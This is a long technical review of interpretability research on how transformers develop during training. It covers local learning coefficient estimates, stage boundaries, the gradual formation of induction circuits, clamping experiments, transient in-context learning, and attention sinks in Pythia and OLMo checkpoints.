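Nobody can measure this volume directly for a model with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that Edmund Lau and others had developed:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ data samples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random parameter settings $w$ near the checkpoint. The sampler draws these settings with probability proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\}$. A larger $n\beta$ makes it avoid high losses more strongly, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps it closer to the checkpoint. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler can move away from the checkpoint without the loss rising much, so the estimate is low.

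The sampling method, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, resembles training with added noise:

1. The sampler starts from a copy of the checkpoint's weights.
2. At each step, it computes the loss on a small batch of data and moves the weights slightly downhill, slightly back toward the checkpoint, and slightly in a random direction.
3. It records the loss and repeats. The steps from one start form a chain.
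4. The researchers average the recorded losses over all steps and several chains, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by $n\beta$.

To estimate the learning coefficient of the two-layer language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$. They used the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve of estimates. The estimates took about 200 GPU hours, while training the model took about 6.

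If we set $\gamma$ to zero, an ideal sampler returns exactly 1/2 for the loss $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. The pull toward the checkpoint changes this. For the loss $aw^2$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a + \gamma}.$$

With the settings above, the estimate is 0.15 for $w^2$ and 0.41 for $10w^2$, although the true LLC is 1/2 in both cases. So the estimate depends partly on steepness, which does not affect the LLC, and its absolute value means little. Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable, but a rise in the estimate can mean either that more directions matter or that the same directions have become steeper.

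### Five stages in a small language model

The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLP layers and about 3.4 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design to match a model that Olsson and colleagues had studied. Hoogland's group trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, though most of their analysis uses one in ten checkpoints. They kept the learning rate constant, so a learning-rate warm-up can't explain the timing of any change.

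Their rule for dividing training into stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate landscapes. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data come in. After $n$ samples, most of the probability lies in the region around a minimum $w^*$ with the lowest free energy, approximately

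$$F_n = n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

The first term favors a low loss and the second a low LLC. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, the balance can favor a simple, less accurate solution when $n$ is small and a complex, more accurate one when $n$ is large. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its LLC is 10 higher, the switch happens at about 9,100 samples.

Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the theory as an analogy. They expected the LLC to level off briefly whenever the model settled into one kind of solution, so they placed a stage boundary wherever the slope of the LLC curve was close to zero. This gave five stages.

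| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Behavior | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one | No change reported |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens | Starts to use token positions; future induction heads begin to compose with first-layer heads |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | No separate change reported | Previous-token scores rise in two first-layer heads |
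| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | ICL score falls | Previous-token scores keep rising; prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found | None found |

The boundary at step 900 best matches a change in the model. To track the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The predictions came closest to these frequencies at about step 900, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score, and then moved away as the model began to use more context. Removing the model's information about token positions made almost no difference before this boundary, but began to hurt its predictions there.

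The last stage takes up two thirds of training, and the loss falls by 0.34 nats during it, almost as much as in the stage when the induction heads form. Hoogland and colleagues could not connect this improvement to any change in the model, so a large gain in performance can happen without any change in the markers researchers have thought to track.

### The induction circuit forms in pieces

The induction circuit takes about a third of the run to form. It first shows up in the composition scores, which researchers compute from the weights alone. The relevant score measures how strongly a second-layer head's keys depend on what a first-layer head writes into the vectors. In an induction circuit, the induction head's keys must depend on the previous-token head's output. The two heads that would become induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of stage 2, at around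 step 900, but not yet with the previous-token heads in particular. In the later stages, they kept composing with the two previous-token heads and composed less with the others.

The previous-token scores of those two heads rose over stages 3 and 4, starting at around step 6,500. The prefix-matching scores of the two induction heads rose in stage 4, and the ICL score fell in the same stage. (The paper's definition of the prefix-matching score has the head attending to the first [A] instead of to the [B] after it. This is probably a slip, since an induction head attends to [B].)

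The prefix-matching score starts to rise about 2,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, after the previous-token score does. From the first composition to the end of stage 4, the number of training steps grows by a factor of 19. Someone who tracked only the prefix-matching and ICL scores would see a single transition in stage 4, because these are the last two pieces to change. A head can begin to compose long before its attention pattern looks like induction, so an induction head may already be forming while the prefix-matching score is flat.

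Stage 4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, which overlaps the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues found in their small models. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the change much earlier, at about 145 million tokens (step 1,400). They fitted it to models with at least 50 million weights, and it may not apply to a model this small, with a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

### The LLC of a single head

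We can't tell from the LLC of a whole model which part of it is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same two-layer model with two narrower versions of the estimate. In one, the sampler changed only the weights of a single head. In the other, they computed the loss on a particular kind of data, such as computer code. They could also combine the two.

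The complexity curves for the 16 heads started out similar and diverged during training. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified separately: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which memorize common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same LLC when measured on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Removing that head hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters more than removing the other did. Wang and colleagues also report that in-context learning develops at different times for the two heads. So even the last step in the circuit's formation, when the induction heads form, consists of at least two events.

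They also found another circuit developing over the same period. To measure how much information each head held about simple sequences, they computed its LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only patterns that such a model can learn. Starting in stage 3, this measure fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. Further tests suggested that the first-layer heads were losing information about some simple sequences and starting to support second-layer heads on harder patterns, such as matching nested brackets. Composition between the two groups of multigram heads increased during stage 4, while the induction heads were forming.

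This complicates the description of stage 4 as the induction stage, because some of the LLC's 8.62 rise in that stage may come from the multigram circuit. Forgetting simple sequences may also contribute to the LLC's unexplained fall in stage 3. Wang and colleagues warn that they cannot check the LLC estimates against true values in transformers, but they have reason to believe that the order of two heads' estimates is correct.

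### Stages in which the LLC falls

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a much smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, on a regression task. Each sequence contains input-output pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus noise. The weights of the sum are fixed within a sequence but differ between sequences, so the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs.

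The LLC curve again divided training into five stages. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the context. By step 40,000, it had learned to use the context, and the LLC had risen by 170. The LLC then fell by 12.3 up to step 126,000 and by another 44.1 up to step 320,000, which undid about a third of the rise. It rose by 3.6 in the last stage. The loss improved slightly in each of the last three stages.

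Many of the model's weights shrank to nearly zero while the LLC fell. The shrinking began in the layer normalization just before the output, which rescales each entry of a vector by a learned weight, and spread to earlier layers. When such a weight reaches zero, the module no longer passes on that entry, so some of the weights that process it can vary freely. This increases degeneracy and should lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture, because it requires weights of exactly zero and other changes may have contributed.

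In this model too, the changes crossed the stage boundaries. The output weights began to collapse toward the end of the second stage, while the LLC was still rising, and some earlier layers began to change halfway through that stage. The model also became worse at using context when the inputs were unusually large, while it kept improving on typical ones.

The learning rate is a possible common cause, since it rose until step 250,000 and then fell. The LLC fell mainly while the learning rate was rising, and began rising again within 70,000 steps of the learning rate's peak. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether the schedule affected the timing of these changes.

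The falls in the LLC are also a problem for the theory, because the transitions that Hoogland and colleagues use to motivate their stage boundaries go from a simple solution to a more complex one. A fall in the LLC at constant loss lowers the free energy too, but they describe a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a similar task to study a solution that forms and then disappears. They drew the sum's hidden weights from a fixed list of $M$ possibilities and trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of up to 32,768 entries and on an unlimited supply. A model can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard method that also works for sums outside the list, or it can memorize the list and average its entries according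 to how well each fits the examples so far. Memorizing is more accurate on the training data but worse on new sums.

With lists of intermediate length, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved toward memorization. Their loss on new sums fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula, which favors ridge regression early because it is simpler, and memorization once the model has seen enough data because its loss is lower. They checked this account with LLC estimates of the two solutions.

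Two behavioral markers can thus move in opposite directions during the same transition. Researchers who tested only finished models would conclude that a model with a list of intermediate length had never learned to generalize.

### How firm the boundaries are

Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behavior. But the five stages cover all of training, so any change must happen during at least one of them. Changes that began or ended at the boundaries would be more informative. In the language model, changes line up well with the boundary at step 900 but less well with later ones, since the composition and previous-token scores change across several boundaries. The researchers also drew the boundaries before looking for changes, which made it easier to find something for each stage.

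The one-layer control model makes the match at step 900 less convincing because the same behavioral changes came with a different pattern in its LLC. It also came closest to the token-pair frequencies, began to use positions, and improved suddenly on common sequences at step 900. But its LLC had been falling since step 400 and reached a low point at step 900, while the two-layer model's LLC paused there during a long rise.

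The boundaries also depend on how researchers locate them. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and look for points where the slope is zero or smaller than a chosen tolerance. They say the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether time is linear or logarithmic, and the tolerance.

These choices matter more for some boundaries than for others. The slope in logarithmic time equals the slope in linear time multiplied by the step number:

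$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt}.$$

The LLC's slope is zero in logarithmic time exactly when it is zero in linear time. The boundaries at step 6,500, where the LLC starts falling, and step 8,500, where it starts rising again, are therefore the same in both, apart from the effects of smoothing. At steps 900 and 17,000, the LLC rises on both sides of the boundary and its slope may never reach zero, so whether these points count as boundaries depends on how close to zero the slope must be. The same slope per step is also 19 times steeper in logarithmic time at step 17,000 than at step 900.

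In the regression model, statistics based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. Hoogland and colleagues attribute this to the steepest directions, which dominate such statistics and hide the changes in degeneracy that the LLC detects. But the result also means that the division into five stages depends on which measure is used.

A more basic objection is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler can then find parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint and return a negative estimate, although a true LLC cannot be negative. Hoogland and colleagues reply that earlier work found sensible estimates away from minima, and that their own estimates were stable throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. But a stronger pull also moves the estimate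 further from the quantity it is meant to approximate, as the quadratic example shows. Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open question why the method works so far from a minimum.

One possible answer is that a checkpoint is close to a minimum for a simplified version of the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives this idea some support. It proves that if removing part of the structure in the data hardly changes the gradients near a checkpoint, then it hardly changes the sampler's path either. The estimate may then describe a simpler dataset without the patterns that the model has not yet begun to learn.

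Others have found the estimator hard to use reliably. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable, with step sizes varying by a factor of 300 across five experiments. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses simple loss functions with exact solutions to separate the sources of error.

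The best reply to these objections is that the stages recur across training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five random seeds, which changed its initial weights and the order of the data. All five runs showed the first four stages, including the small fall in the LLC in stage 3, which could be mistaken for noise in a single run. In three of the five, the last stage split in two. The regression model showed the same five stages with every seed.

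The repeat runs make it unlikely that the main features of the curve are accidents of sampling. But all of them used the same architecture, data source and vocabulary, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary makes the pause at step 900 more prominent. For the additional runs they report the loss and the LLC but not the scores of individual heads, so the repeats are better evidence for the stages than for their coincidence with changes inside the model.

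### Moving the circuit by changing the data

Later work on the same model added a marker called susceptibility, which connects individual heads to individual tokens in the data. The sampler varies one head's weights slightly and records how the model's overall loss and its loss on one token change. If the variations that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on that token, the head probably helps to predict it. *Structural Inference* (2025) found that the second-strongest pattern in these measurements separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. The same pattern also separated repeated text from word endings.

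*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows susceptibilities through training. It places the ends of stages 3 and 4 at steps 9,000 and 17,500, each 500 steps later than Hoogland and colleagues do. It also identifies a structure devoted to spaces, line breaks and similar tokens, which the earlier work had missed. This structure started to separate from the rest during stages 2 and 3, so the earlier list of changes in these stages was incomplete.

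Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely connected with the induction circuit, then changed how much these tokens counted in the training loss. Giving the tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less made it form later or not at all. This is more than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers chose the intervention in advance and the circuit responded as they predicted. However, the reweighting also directly rewards the model for predicting repeated text, so it can change the behavior and the structure together without showing which depends on which.

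In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets, using training data that allowed two perfect solutions. A model could check whether the brackets were properly nested or only whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The theory predicts that when two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more likely to win. Wang and Murfet chose training examples that would raise the LLC of the solution they did not want, and the share of models that learned each solution shifted.

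Here the LLC helped researchers influence the outcome of training instead of describing it afterwards, but they did not predict when a transition would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that researchers have so far matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training, and that nobody has used it to predict a transition.

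## Small models in which parts of the induction circuit can be fixed

Wang and Murfet's reweighting moved the induction circuit and the behavior together. To separate them, researchers can fix one part of the circuit in its finished form and observe how the rest develops during training. In the smeared-key models, a change to the architecture supplied one part. In a small model with an artificial task, researchers can supply any part, because they know in advance which token each head should attend to and what it should copy. Training takes only minutes, so they can repeat the experiment with a different part fixed each time.

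### A plateau and a drop

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers, with eight heads per layer, to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters, each followed by its label, and then a "query" character that matched one of the two. The model had to give the matching character's label. The researchers randomly reassigned the five possible labels for every sequence, so memorizing which label went with which character did not help. For the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, the answer is 0, and an induction circuit finds it the same way it completes any repeated pattern. The learning rate stayed constant, as in Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

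Guessing among five labels gives 20 percent accuracy. The models soon reached about 50 percent and stayed there. They had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the context, but they gave both about the same probability, which produces a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Then the loss suddenly dropped to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. The models also handled characters and label pairs they had not seen in training.

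The structural marker was induction strength, defined as a second-layer head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. It rose as the loss dropped. The two markers overlap, because a head that attends to the correct label and copies it will give the correct answer, so their changing together is weak evidence on its own.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether first-layer heads affect the output directly, by removing these heads' outputs while holding fixed the second layer's attention and the values it copied. This preserved the first layer's contribution to the second. In the finished model, the removal lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, but at checkpoints before the drop it raised the loss. The first-layer heads therefore had a direct role early in training, perhaps through simple rules linking a label to a later character, and then lost it. This means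 the model was already using its context before it had induction heads, in a way that ablating the finished model would not reveal.

Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and they could replace each other. Accuracy was still about 98 percent with the strongest removed, and removing any other had almost no effect. The model also learned the task when trained with only one second-layer head active, whichever of the eight it was, but more slowly than with all eight.

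### Fixing one part at a time

The main method, clamping, fixes some of the model's internal activations at ideal values throughout training while gradient descent adjusts everything else. This shows how one part affects the learning of the others, whereas an ablation at a checkpoint shows only what the model depends on at that moment.

Copying the first layer's weights from a finished model did not work well as a clamp. The second layer learned much faster when the finished model had started from the same random weights. Each run stores information in different directions of the vectors, and the second layer has to learn where to look. Singh and colleagues therefore fixed activations instead. To clamp the whole first layer on the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, they proceeded as follows:

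1. They gave the second layer the input A, A, 0, B, A, which is what perfect previous-token heads would supply, with the query left in place.
2. They recorded where the second-layer head attended.
3. They ran the second layer again on the original sequence, using the recorded attention, so that it could copy the labels.

They used only the strongest second-layer head for these experiments and compared the resulting loss curves.

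| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Nearly the same curve, slightly shifted |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
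| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential decline |

The researchers concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop: the previous-token step in the first layer, and the matching and copying steps in the second. Earlier work had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

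Supplying attention to the previous token from the start of training hardly changed when the loss dropped, although researchers often use this attention pattern as a sign that induction heads are about to form. The timing hardly changed because the first-layer head still had to learn to pass on what it attended to, and the second layer still had to learn to use it. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of them normally help with copying.

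Clamping can also show which part causes a delay. The full model's loss dropped later when the task had more kinds of characters or more labels, and the delay looked similar in both cases. Clamping showed that more characters slowed only matching, while more labels slowed only copying. The division into three subcircuits held for all five sets of starting weights, but the effect of labels was less consistent, since 15 labels sometimes took no longer to learn than 10.

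### Why gradual parts change together

Copying, learned alone, improves smoothly, and so (nearly) does matching. To explain how they can produce an abrupt drop together, Singh and colleagues used a toy model in which gradient descent learns three vectors whose product must match a target. The simplest version replaces the vectors with three numbers and sets the target to 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

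The equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so all three grow slowly while they are small. If they start at 0.01, they take about 90 units of time to reach 0.1, and the loss falls by only 0.2 percent. In the next 10 units the loss falls by more than 90 percent. Clamping one number at 1 cuts the time the others need to reach one half from 98 units to about 4. Clamping two cuts the time for the third to 0.7 units and removes the plateau.

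The "gradual" parts are learned gradually only when the others are already in place. In normal training they speed up together, so markers for all three will jump at about the same time, even though each part can be learned by itself without a jump. Singh and colleagues also showed this in the transformer. They took checkpoints from an ordinary run, replaced the second-layer attention with a perfect pattern, and used the loss to measure how well the model could copy at each checkpoint. Copying improved abruptly by this measure, but smoothly in the run with matching clamped.

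If the parts of the induction circuit are useful only together, we should therefore expect them to develop together. Observing this supports the idea that the parts depend on each other, but it doesn't show which part limits the speed of learning. Tracking more markers across ordinary checkpoints may not help identify that part.

### Three numbers and a quadratic wait

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, mathematically derived an order for the changes. Their task is similar, with $N$ item-label pairs and a final query. They simplified the transformer to two layers with one head each, and each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it, which keeps different pieces of information separate.

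The model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the item vectors, or 28,672 for $D = 32$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves the weights in only 19 directions for any $D$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or positions leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The average gradient then has the same symmetry, so each block of the weight matrices can only be zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's.

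Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in their experiments, and together they form an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers froze the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way, but slightly faster. They then proved that the three numbers pass one half in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. The time to reach one half grows in proportion to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$. For the proof, they also assumed that the input vectors are perpendicular to each other and that the query is always about the last pair.

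The model learns the output step first. An untrained attention layer returns the average of everything in the context, including the correct label, so passing that average on helps a little. The second layer can then start matching, because even an untrained first layer mixes a faint trace of each item into its label. The trace has a strength of about $1/N$ and the second layer's attention to the right label is also about $1/N$, so the training signal for matching is only about $1/N^2$. The model learns to attend to the previous token last, once the matching step can use it.

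For long contexts, and until $\alpha$ becomes large, their equations reduce to approximately

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}.$$

Solving these gives times of about $0.7N$ for $\gamma$, $0.96N^2$ for $\beta$ and $1.7N^2$ for $\alpha$. The growth of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ runs away at about $2.5N^2$, and the loss drops only then. With 16 pairs, learning the output step alone can lower the loss by only 3 percent, and the loss is still within 4 percent of its starting value when $\alpha$ passes one half. By Muşat and colleagues' definition, in-context learning has "emerged" at that point, but the model's behavior has barely changed.

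This predicts that weight-based markers will move well before the loss does, and that the lag will grow with the square of the context length while staying a fixed fraction of the total wait before the loss drops. The second layer's attention to the correct label should rise as the loss drops, since the loss in this model depends on little else. The order was loosely similar in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, where composition in the weights changed first and the prefix-matching and ICL scores changed last.

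Emergence times depend on the threshold here too. In their experiments on emergence times, Muşat and colleagues counted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as emerged once they reached 0.1 instead of 0.5, to make the separation easier to see. According to the approximate equations, $\alpha$ takes 1.8 times as long as $\beta$ to emerge with a threshold of 0.5, but 4.3 times as long with a threshold of 0.1.

Two differences in setup may explain the apparent conflict between the theory and the clamping result for previous-token attention. According to the equations, if $\alpha$ were large from the start, $\beta$ could grow at a rate of about $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$, so learning should speed up greatly. But Singh and colleagues used only two pairs, where $N$ and $N^2$ are not far apart. Their models also had to learn to pass on the previous token, a step that Muşat and colleagues built into the architecture.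 Clamping previous-token attention in an ordinary transformer at several context lengths would test the prediction properly.

The quadratic wait does not carry over directly to language models. In Muşat and colleagues' theory, doubling the number of pairs makes the wait four times as long. Aoyama and colleagues' formula counts tokens, and dividing it by the tokens per step shows that doubling the context size reduces the number of steps before induction heads emerge by about 35 percent. Muşat and colleagues' task gives the model one prediction per sequence, whereas a language model makes a prediction at every token, so longer texts give it more predictions to learn from. Text length is also a poor guide to the distance between repeated words, which may matter more. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clusters of repeated items shorten the effective context.

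### In-context learning that fades

Only in-context learning could solve the tasks described so far. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), each character kept the same label throughout training and the context always included examples of the query's class, so a model could either read the label from the context or memorize it in its weights. To tell which it was doing, the researchers tested it on sequences with new labels, where only the context helps.

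Their 12-layer transformers first learned to use the context and later lost the ability, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million. Deeper models lost the ability at about the same rate, and models trained on more character classes lost it more slowly. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the models were trained.

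Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in two-layer attention-only models. By the end of training, the models recognized the correct label by a link between character and label stored in the weights, even when the label stood next to the wrong character. They still needed the label to be somewhere in the context, so the strategy was not pure memorization. To see which strategy was in control, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the models gave the label that the context attached to the query, but late in training they gave the one they had seen in training.

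The second layer hardly changed during this switch. Putting the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints left the behavior almost the same at every checkpoint after the initial plateau. Freezing the first layer at a given point in training stopped the behavior from changing after that point. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while the second-layer heads kept doing the same computation on different inputs.

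Whether the induction heads count as having survived depends on the marker. On sequences with swapped labels, the second-layer heads first attended to the label that induction would choose and later to the other one. An attention-based score therefore shows induction heads forming and then disappearing, while a marker based on the second layer's weights would show almost no change. The training loss doesn't show the switch, because both strategies give the correct answer on the training data.

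The name "coopetition" means that the two strategies both help and displace each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the model got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers supplied second-layer weights from a model that had already switched to the stored links. Second-layer weights from a model that had never been able to use in-context learning also helped, but only if they came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into its training.

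In-context learning does not always fade. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that it persisted in one synthetic task and faded only partly in a task with handwritten characters. The paper attributes fading to the relative accuracy of the two strategies at the end of training. The 2025 experiments support this explanation. In-context learning became as accurate as the other strategy and persisted, including in a 12-layer model, when the context contained the same picture as the query instead of another drawing of the same character.

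### What the tasks share with language and what they lack

The two-layer attention-only transformer is the same kind of model that Olsson and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues trained on text, and the circuit has the same function in both settings. The explanation for why its parts speed up together requires only that each part be useless without the others. The clamping experiments therefore make it plausible that behavioral and structural changes in language models happen together partly because of the circuit's own structure.

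But in text, the parts can be useful separately. Information about the previous token helps to predict common phrases, so a previous-token head can start to form without an induction head. That may be why the pieces of the circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' model appeared over a long stretch of training. Also, in the artificial tasks, the model has only one important thing left to learn after the plateau, so the loss falls all at once. In a language model, the same change makes only a small bump in the loss curve.

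The small models are sensitive to design and data choices in ways that affect timing. In the 2025 experiments, in-context learning emerged in two-layer models with only one of the three position-encoding methods tried. Adding MLP layers left the main result similar, but with fewer pictures per character, in-context learning faded and then returned.

Clamping will be hard to transfer to ordinary text, because the researcher must know the ideal activations in advance. These are clear for random repeated tokens, but in ordinary text a head may do several jobs, and nobody can write down the correct attention pattern for each sentence. The 2023 experiments also did not include large language models. Singh and colleagues noted that language has many rarely used words, a property that slowed the fading in their tasks, so a language model might need much longer training to show it. Researchers can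 check whether induction heads come and go in large models only by examining the checkpoints of those models.

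## Induction heads and attention sinks in three one-billion-parameter models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of three open language models and found that induction heads appear and disappear during ordinary training. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE 1B-7B on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a token passes through only 8 of 64 sets of weights, so each token uses about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion weights. Pythia has 128 attention heads, and the other two models have 256 each.

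In this single-author preprint, Xu tracked only structural markers through training, not the loss or the ICL score. Xu measured one behavior, how often a model completes a pair of random tokens that it has seen once before, and did so only to test the effect of removing heads. The study can therefore show whether different structural changes happen together, but not whether induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

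### Heads that attend to the first token

In trained language models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep a model from mixing information from different positions too much. If every training text starts with a special marker, the marker becomes the sink. Otherwise, the sink is whichever token comes first, and it is slightly weaker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks in small models too, even on random text.

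Attention sinks and induction heads are both attention patterns that develop during training, and Xu writes that people sometimes treat them as one "attention emergence". Olsson and colleagues did not include sinks among the four changes that made up the phase change they described in 2022, so a finding that sinks form separately would not count against their result.

### Sorting the heads

To classify heads, Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each contains one pair, [A][B], and later a second [A]. For each head, Xu measured how much attention the second [A] gives to certain positions. An induction head attends to [B], a previous-token head to the token just before, a duplicate-token head to the first [A], and a sink head to the first token of the sequence. Selectivity compares this attention with what the head would give if it spread its attention evenly:

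$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. Xu assigns each head to the class with its highest selectivity, provided that this is at least 30. To count as part of the induction circuit, a head needs an induction selectivity of at least 50, whatever its class. The threshold for previous-token heads is 100.

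The threshold of 50 comes from a smaller model, Pythia 410M. When Xu (2026) removed every head above 50 from that model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the companion paper on the method, its accuracy on the repeated pairs fell to zero. The threshold works less well in Pythia 1B, where three heads pass it but six heads above 30 make up the full circuit.

The reported selectivities don't fit the printed formula. With 256 tokens and one target position, selectivity cannot exceed 255, but Xu reports a value of 585 for one OLMoE head and values in the millions for some previous-token heads. Xu probably divided by the head's average attention to the other positions instead. If so, a selectivity of 50 means about 16 percent of the head's attention goes to the target, compared with 20 percent under the printed formula.

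### When the two kinds of head appeared

The table gives the first checkpoint at which each condition held, in billions of tokens, with the previous checkpoint on Xu's list in brackets. Each condition began to hold somewhere between the two.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 (1.1) | 23 (10) | 20 (none earlier) |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 300 (80) | 264 (117) | 419 (104) |
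| Ratio of the two dates | about 50 | 11.5 | 21 |

The separation is clearest in OLMo. It had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and at 52 billion Xu's tables still show no sinks among its 256 heads. Sinks made up 7 percent of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70 percent at 264 billion. No choice of threshold would make these two changes simultaneous. (In one passage Xu dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens, which contradicts the tables.)

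OLMoE gives weaker evidence. Its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has at least five induction heads and a few sinks, so the public checkpoints don't show which came first. But the sinks kept spreading long after the induction circuit had reached its full size. They made up 3.5 percent of heads at 20 billion tokens, 42 percent at 104 billion and 76 percent at the end of training.

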